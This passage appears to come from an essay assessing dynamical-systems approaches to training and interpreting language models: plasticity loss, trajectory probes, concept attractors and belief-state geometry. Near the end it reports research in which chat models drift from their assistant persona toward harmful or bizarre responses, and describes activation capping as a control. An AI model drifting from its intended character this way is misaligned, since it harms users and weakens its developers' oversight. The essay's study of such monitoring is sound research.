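Inactive units are one likely cause. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x − 5) and its input x is always between 0 and 1. It always outputs zero, and small changes to its weights make no difference, so its gradient is zero and training doesn't change it. A unit that is active but has an outgoing weight of zero also contributes nothing, but training can change that weight and put the unit to use. Swapping one unit for the other would change what the network can learn but not the function it computes. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually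 resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random weights.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding tables. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each time, and copies of them regularly tried to learn Vietnamese. At first the earlier training helped, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese less efficiently. For a model with P parameters, this began after roughly

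T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

rounds of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed together, so sudden changes of language can't be the whole cause.

This is the best case for paying attention to history. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also measured the size of the weights, the number of inactive units and the behaviour of the attention heads, but none consistently tracked the decline. In one model, the weights shrank on average while its learning got worse. The cause must be somewhere in the weights, because the researchers reset the rest of the training program before each task. But for now, a model's size and the length of its training predict the decline better than any of these measurements. The prediction is still rough, because the formula fit two of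 the eight models poorly and the effects were small. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion.

The effects of long training can be worth keeping even when they make new data harder to learn. *FIRE* (2026) reports that language models learned new data less well after longer earlier training, but that erasing all their weights and starting again gave even worse results.

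### When learning never stops

The argument against history is useful because training and use are usually separate. In 2024 Dohare and colleagues described the standard practice as freezing a language model's weights before release. Brains have no such division, since their connections change while they work. In terms of the single tanh unit, both the activity x and the feedback strength w change all the time:

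x(t+1) = tanh(w(t) x(t) + u(t))

w(t+1) = w(t) + 0.01 x(t+1)²

Suppose w starts at 0.9 and x at 0. After an input of 1 for a single step, the activity fades to zero and w ends at about 0.92. After the same input for 20 steps, w has passed the bifurcation at 1 and reached 1.08, so the activity persists. If we now set x to zero in both cases, the two units look alike, but the next pulse will fade in one and leave a lasting memory in the other. (A real synapse would also need something to stop w from growing forever.)

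The pair (x, w) is still a state with a fixed transition rule, and a function with memory can include w in its memory. But the way we can study the system changes. Researchers can reset a frozen network and test the same network a thousand times. Each test of a brain may change it slightly, so the order of the tests can matter.

Spivak and Hosgood (2021), in *Deep neural networks as nested dynamical systems*, propose artificial systems that have no separate training phase and whose connections change as they run. The proposal is purely mathematical, and they describe its applications as unexplored.

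A language model that kept learning after release would resemble a brain in some of these ways. Results of tests run before its release would gradually stop applying to it, and copies with different users would become different models. Its behaviour would also influence what it learned next. In one of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, a simulated ant learned to walk from data that its own movements produced. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse until it failed in every episode, although its surroundings had not changed.

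The resemblance would depend on how often the weights changed. If a company updated a model every night, its weights would be fixed all day, and the argument that training history doesn't matter would apply until the next update. If the weights changed with every token, the model would be more like the unit with a changing w. Even then, its developers could save its complete state and restore it later, which nobody can do with a brain.

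## What do dynamical methods add to the interpretability of language models?

Developers can read every number inside a language model, and analysis by circuits and features already studies these internals without describing the model as a dynamical system. Researchers train linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activity in one layer. They also copy activity from one run into another to find out which parts affect the output. They have used such methods to trace, for example, how a model completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

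Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, object that these methods mostly study snapshots or local causes and neglect how activity develops over time. That is a fair description, but it doesn't show that anything useful is missing. To show that, a dynamical method should pass three tests:

1. It predicts something that researchers could not already tell from the model's features or outputs.
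2. It beats a simpler probe that reads a single state, and does so because of the dynamics, not just because it has more activity to read.
3. An intervention confirms it. If a method implies that a state will return after a disturbance, someone has to disturb the state and check.

### Reading the movement between layers

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, look for signs of correct reasoning in how the residual stream changes from layer to layer. They give a model a question followed by a possible answer and record the vector h(t, l) for each token t after each layer l. They then calculate the displacement

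d(t, l) = h(t, l+1) − h(t, l),

which is the update that one layer makes. Information that stays the same from layer to layer, such as which word the token is, should largely cancel out in the subtraction.

Damirchi and colleagues first tried simple measures borrowed from mechanics, such as the length of each displacement and how sharply the path bends. None identified correct answers consistently across benchmarks in Llama 3.1 8B, and they were even less consistent in Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers therefore trained an LSTM to predict from the ordered sequence of all displacements whether the answer is correct.

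They trained the LSTM on one set of questions at a time and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the final token's vector in the middle layer. With Llama, the LSTM did better than the probe on unfamiliar benchmarks for all eight training sets, by an average of 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the set. Choosing a better layer would have improved the probe by at most about two points.

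About half of one of the larger leads comes from a single odd result. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the LSTM was 8.8 points ahead on average, but only 4.2 points ahead without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It scored 96.9% on BoolQ, while an LSTM trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%.

Damirchi and colleagues also varied what the classifier could read. The table shows the average accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks, in per cent:

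| What the classifier reads | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state in the middle layer | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| All displacements, in no order | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| All displacements, in order | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| All states, in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

On average, reading every layer and token gains 4.0 points over the probe, and reading them in order gains another 4.6. Using displacements instead of states gains only 0.8 points and helps in just one of the three columns, so the study gives little evidence that displacements are more informative than states.

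The gain from order seems to be better evidence for dynamics, though layer identity could explain it more simply. The classifier that ignores order also has no information about which layer each displacement came from, and the same update may mean different things in layers 5 and 25. Labelling each displacement with its layer, without processing the layers in sequence, would distinguish between the two explanations.

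The LSTM predicts which answers are correct on questions outside its training data. But the prediction comes from a trained classifier, and Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric features it uses remain implicit. They leave interventions to future work.

### What movement leaves out

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that the meaning of an update depends on the state it starts from, so displacements alone are not enough. Similarly, whether a pulse flips the tanh unit with w = 2 depends on the unit's state. A dynamical description always includes the state, so a method that reads only displacements gives an incomplete one.

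(Strictly, the displacements leave out very little, since adding them up recovers everything except the token's state in the first layer. But a trained classifier may not learn to do this addition.)

The two studies seem to disagree about how well movement works. Damirchi and colleagues report 82.2% for an LSTM trained and tested on ARC-Challenge. The later study trained such an LSTM on the same model and benchmark and got 62.2%, below the 69.0% of a linear probe.

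The later study measured how often the correct answer scored higher than every wrong one, which happens 25% of the time by chance with four options. Damirchi and colleagues' classifier judges each answer without seeing the others. If they counted each judgement separately, a classifier that rejected every answer would score 75%, so the two studies' figures would not be comparable. For Llama, the studies agree much better on the movement reader's lead over a probe, which was about 5.7 points on unfamiliar benchmarks in both, averaged over all the training sets. For Qwen2.5-14B, Damirchi and colleagues found a lead of 9 to 17 points, depending on the training set, while the later study found the two methods level. The studies used partly different benchmarks, and the later one chose its probe's layer by testing all of them instead of taking the middle one, which may explain some of the gap.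 On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the later study's probe was 2.5 points ahead.

The later study then added two components that read states. One uses only the direction of the answer's state vectors in six layers. The other assigns the state at the end of the answer to one of 128 regions. On unfamiliar reasoning benchmarks, the combined detector beat the movement reader by 7 to 12 points and the linear probe by 10 to 21.

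To find out which component was responsible, the researchers trained a version that scores each one separately. The table shows how often each selected the right answer, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Movement | Direction | Region | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 59.4 | 73.2 | 64.7 | 75.1 |
| Story Cloze (endings of stories) | 81.6 | 94.8 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| FACTOR-expert (factual errors) | 40.3 | 69.5 | 41.1 | 57.2 |
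| VitaminC (claims checked against evidence) | 60.3 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 65.0 |

The direction reader beats the movement reader on three of the four benchmarks, with less than 1% of the parameters. It does not read displacements or process the layers in sequence, so most of the improvement seems to come from reading several well-chosen layers. The choice of layers matters more than their number, since six layers from the middle third of Llama averaged 75.6%, while all 32 averaged 74.0%.

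Movement may still add something, especially on VitaminC, where it is the best single component. Training a detector on the two state readers alone would show how much it adds. Neither study changed the model's activity to check whether the signals affect its answers.

### Averages described as attractors

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, noticed that prompts about the same subject, such as Harry Potter or the programming language Python, produce similar states in certain layers of Llama 3.1 8B even when the prompts share few words. They suggest that these layers act as a contraction, a rule that brings any two states closer together, and that each concept has its own attractor.

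But repeating a single contraction sends every state to the same fixed point, so the concepts Harry Potter and Python would share one. Chytas and Singh avoid this by fitting a separate contraction to each concept, although the model applies the same layers to every prompt. A single continuous rule with several attracting fixed points must push some states apart, as the tanh unit with w = 2 does near zero. The fits are also weak evidence when the number of prompts is far below 4,096, the number of values in each state, because a matrix of that size can fit almost any mapping between so few points.

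One steering method estimates an attractor by averaging a model's states in one layer over all the prompts about a concept. It uses the layer in which the concepts are easiest to tell apart. Adding or subtracting this average can change what the model writes. When a model rewrote offensive comments, subtracting the average for toxic sentences reduced a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7. An earlier steering method, which needs pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, reached 39.5 and kept slightly more of the original wording. In another test, adding the average for a programming language made the model translate code into that language without being told to.

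These interventions show that the averages affect the output, but not that they are attractors, because adding a vector to one layer is ordinary steering and works just as well if the vector is a feature. To test for an attractor, one could push the state of a Harry Potter prompt away from its usual path in an early layer and see whether it returns by layer 24. One could also measure how far it must be pushed before it ends up among the prompts about Narnia.

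### An index borrowed from neuroscience

Ugail and Howard studied activity from one token to the next in GPT-2-medium, a model from 2019 with 345 million parameters. They recorded 128 of its units while it wrote 256 tokens, and combined two measures that neuroscientists use to compare waking and unconscious brains. One describes how long fluctuations persist, and the other how much the synchrony between units varies. They did this 15 times in each of five conditions:

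| Condition | Average index |
|---|---|
| Explaining or reasoning | 0.41 |
| Reasoning prompts, with random noise in the top layers' weights | 0.19 |
| Reasoning prompts, with most attention heads in the top layers removed | 0.17 |
| Reasoning prompts, at very high temperature | −0.19 |
| Repeating a word or phrase | −0.58 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the reasoning condition differed significantly only from the high-temperature condition. For the comparison between reasoning and repetition, the paper reports a t value of 2.48, but its standard errors imply a value of about 7.9, so at least one of the reported numbers must be wrong.

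Even with correct statistics, the index would have told us little that is new, because anyone reading the text can see whether the model is repeating "hello" or writing nonsense. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that their conditions differ in simple ways, such as the variety of words, but they don't compare the index with a measure of that variety or with a probe. When they damaged the model, the index fell only slightly, and in the early layers it was higher with heads removed than in the intact model.

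### A model's uncertainty as a moving state

A stronger case for dynamics starts with a theory of what a good predictor has to keep track of. For example, suppose a machine is always in one of two hidden states, A or B. It prints 1 with probability 80% in A and 20% in B, and otherwise prints 0. After each symbol, it switches states with probability 10%.

Someone who sees only the symbols can't know the machine's state but can calculate the probability b that it is in A. After a 1, the new value is

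b′ = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)).

The fraction is the probability that the machine was in A when it printed the 1, and the rest of the formula allows for a switch. After a 0, the 0.8 and 0.2 inside the fraction trade places. This is what happens to an observer who starts with no idea of the machine's state:

| Symbol seen | Probability of A | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
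| none yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The observer's list of probabilities, here (b, 1 − b), is called a belief state. It is a state in the dynamical sense because the current belief and the next symbol determine the next belief. If the machine kept printing 1s, b would approach a fixed point at about 0.87, whatever its starting value.

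Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the rule for any number of hidden states as

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1),

where η is the belief state and x is the symbol. T(x) is a table of the probabilities that the machine prints x while moving from one given state to another. The 1 in the denominator is a column of ones, which adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

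Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on such symbols would represent these beliefs. For a process with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the reachable points form a fractal. They trained a transformer on this process and looked for a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the belief states. The mapped activity closely reproduced the fractal, even for activity they hadn't used to fit the map. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal disappeared.

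A model might need only the probabilities of the next symbol, though, and in this process those contain the same information as the beliefs. In other processes, two different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after. Suppose a machine repeats the pattern 0, 1, then a random 0 or 1, and an observer doesn't know where in the pattern it started. After "01", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it is certainly 0. After "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time.

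Shai and colleagues tested a more complicated process of this kind, with 36 possible beliefs. Distances in the transformer's activity matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The match to the beliefs required the activity of all the layers together, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions between beliefs.

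This work combines the two kinds of description. Each belief is a representation that an ordinary linear probe can find, and the update rule specifies how the belief changes with each symbol. The rule also determines which beliefs can occur, so the theory predicted the fractal before anyone looked for it. The dynamical theory specified what the probe should look for, though the probe itself needed no information about movement.

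### Belief states in larger models

Those transformers were small and had been trained on the process itself. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six ordinary language models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3.5, that had to learn each process from the prompt. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters, with stretches such as "F Q V F Q", generated by one of 40 hidden processes. Most of the processes were new, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

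After enough letters, linear probes could recover the beliefs from the residual stream, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. R² was very low for shuffled or random beliefs. The probes found information beyond next-letter predictions in exactly the cases where the theory implies that beliefs contain it.

These results call for caution, partly because Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well. A probe trained for one process could also read beliefs about a related process better than the theory implies, so some of what the probes found isn't specific to the process. The models' predictions were also imperfect. Qwen3.5-9B's were typically about as accurate as predictions based on only the last three to five letters.

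The researchers also intervened on the part of the activity the probes had identified, and found that the models use it to make predictions. Patching and steering it left the predictions about as good as the untouched model's, but replacing the belief with an unrelated one made them much worse.

This is stronger evidence for the representation than for the dynamics. A transformer can attend to all the earlier symbols, so it may calculate each belief afresh instead of updating the previous one. Changing one belief and measuring the next would help show which it does. Suppose a model has received 1, 1 from the two-state machine, we change its belief that the machine is in state A from 0.84 to 0.20, and the next symbol is another 1. The new belief should be 0.50 if the model updates the altered one, and 0.86 if it works from the symbols alone.

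It is also unclear how far the theory extends to ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden process. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and found 13 candidates. Such a shape can arise without encoding beliefs, so the researchers checked whether position within the shape predicts more than any single feature does. Position had a clear advantage in three groups near the corners and in four groups in the interior. The researchers call this preliminary evidence.

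### Drift away from the assistant character

Companies train chatbots to act as a helpful assistant, but a model can gradually drift from this character during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures this drift along a single direction in activation space. The researchers compared the activations of models playing many characters and found that the main direction of variation indicates how far a model is from its usual assistant character. They then tracked the model's position along this direction through whole conversations.

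The model stayed close to the assistant persona during coding, instructions and other limited tasks. It reliably moved away when users made emotional disclosures or pressed it to reflect on its own workings. The researchers countered this with activation capping, which pushes the model's activity back only when its position along the axis leaves the normal range. This reduced harmful or bizarre responses without making the model less capable.

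The intervention is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour, and tracking position along the axis over time shows which conversations are risky. But the method is a feature analysis repeated at many points in a conversation. Capping can be done without a rule for how the position changes, because it uses only the current position and a limit.

A dynamical account would have to predict the model's next position from its present one and the user's next message, more accurately than the message alone would allow. To test this, one could ask for the same piece of code after an hour of emotional conversation and after an hour of programming. If the model returns to the assistant character equally fast in both cases, its earlier drift has no lasting effect, and the latest message may be enough to predict its position. If it takes longer to return after the emotional conversation, the next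 step would be to find out how large a push brings it back.
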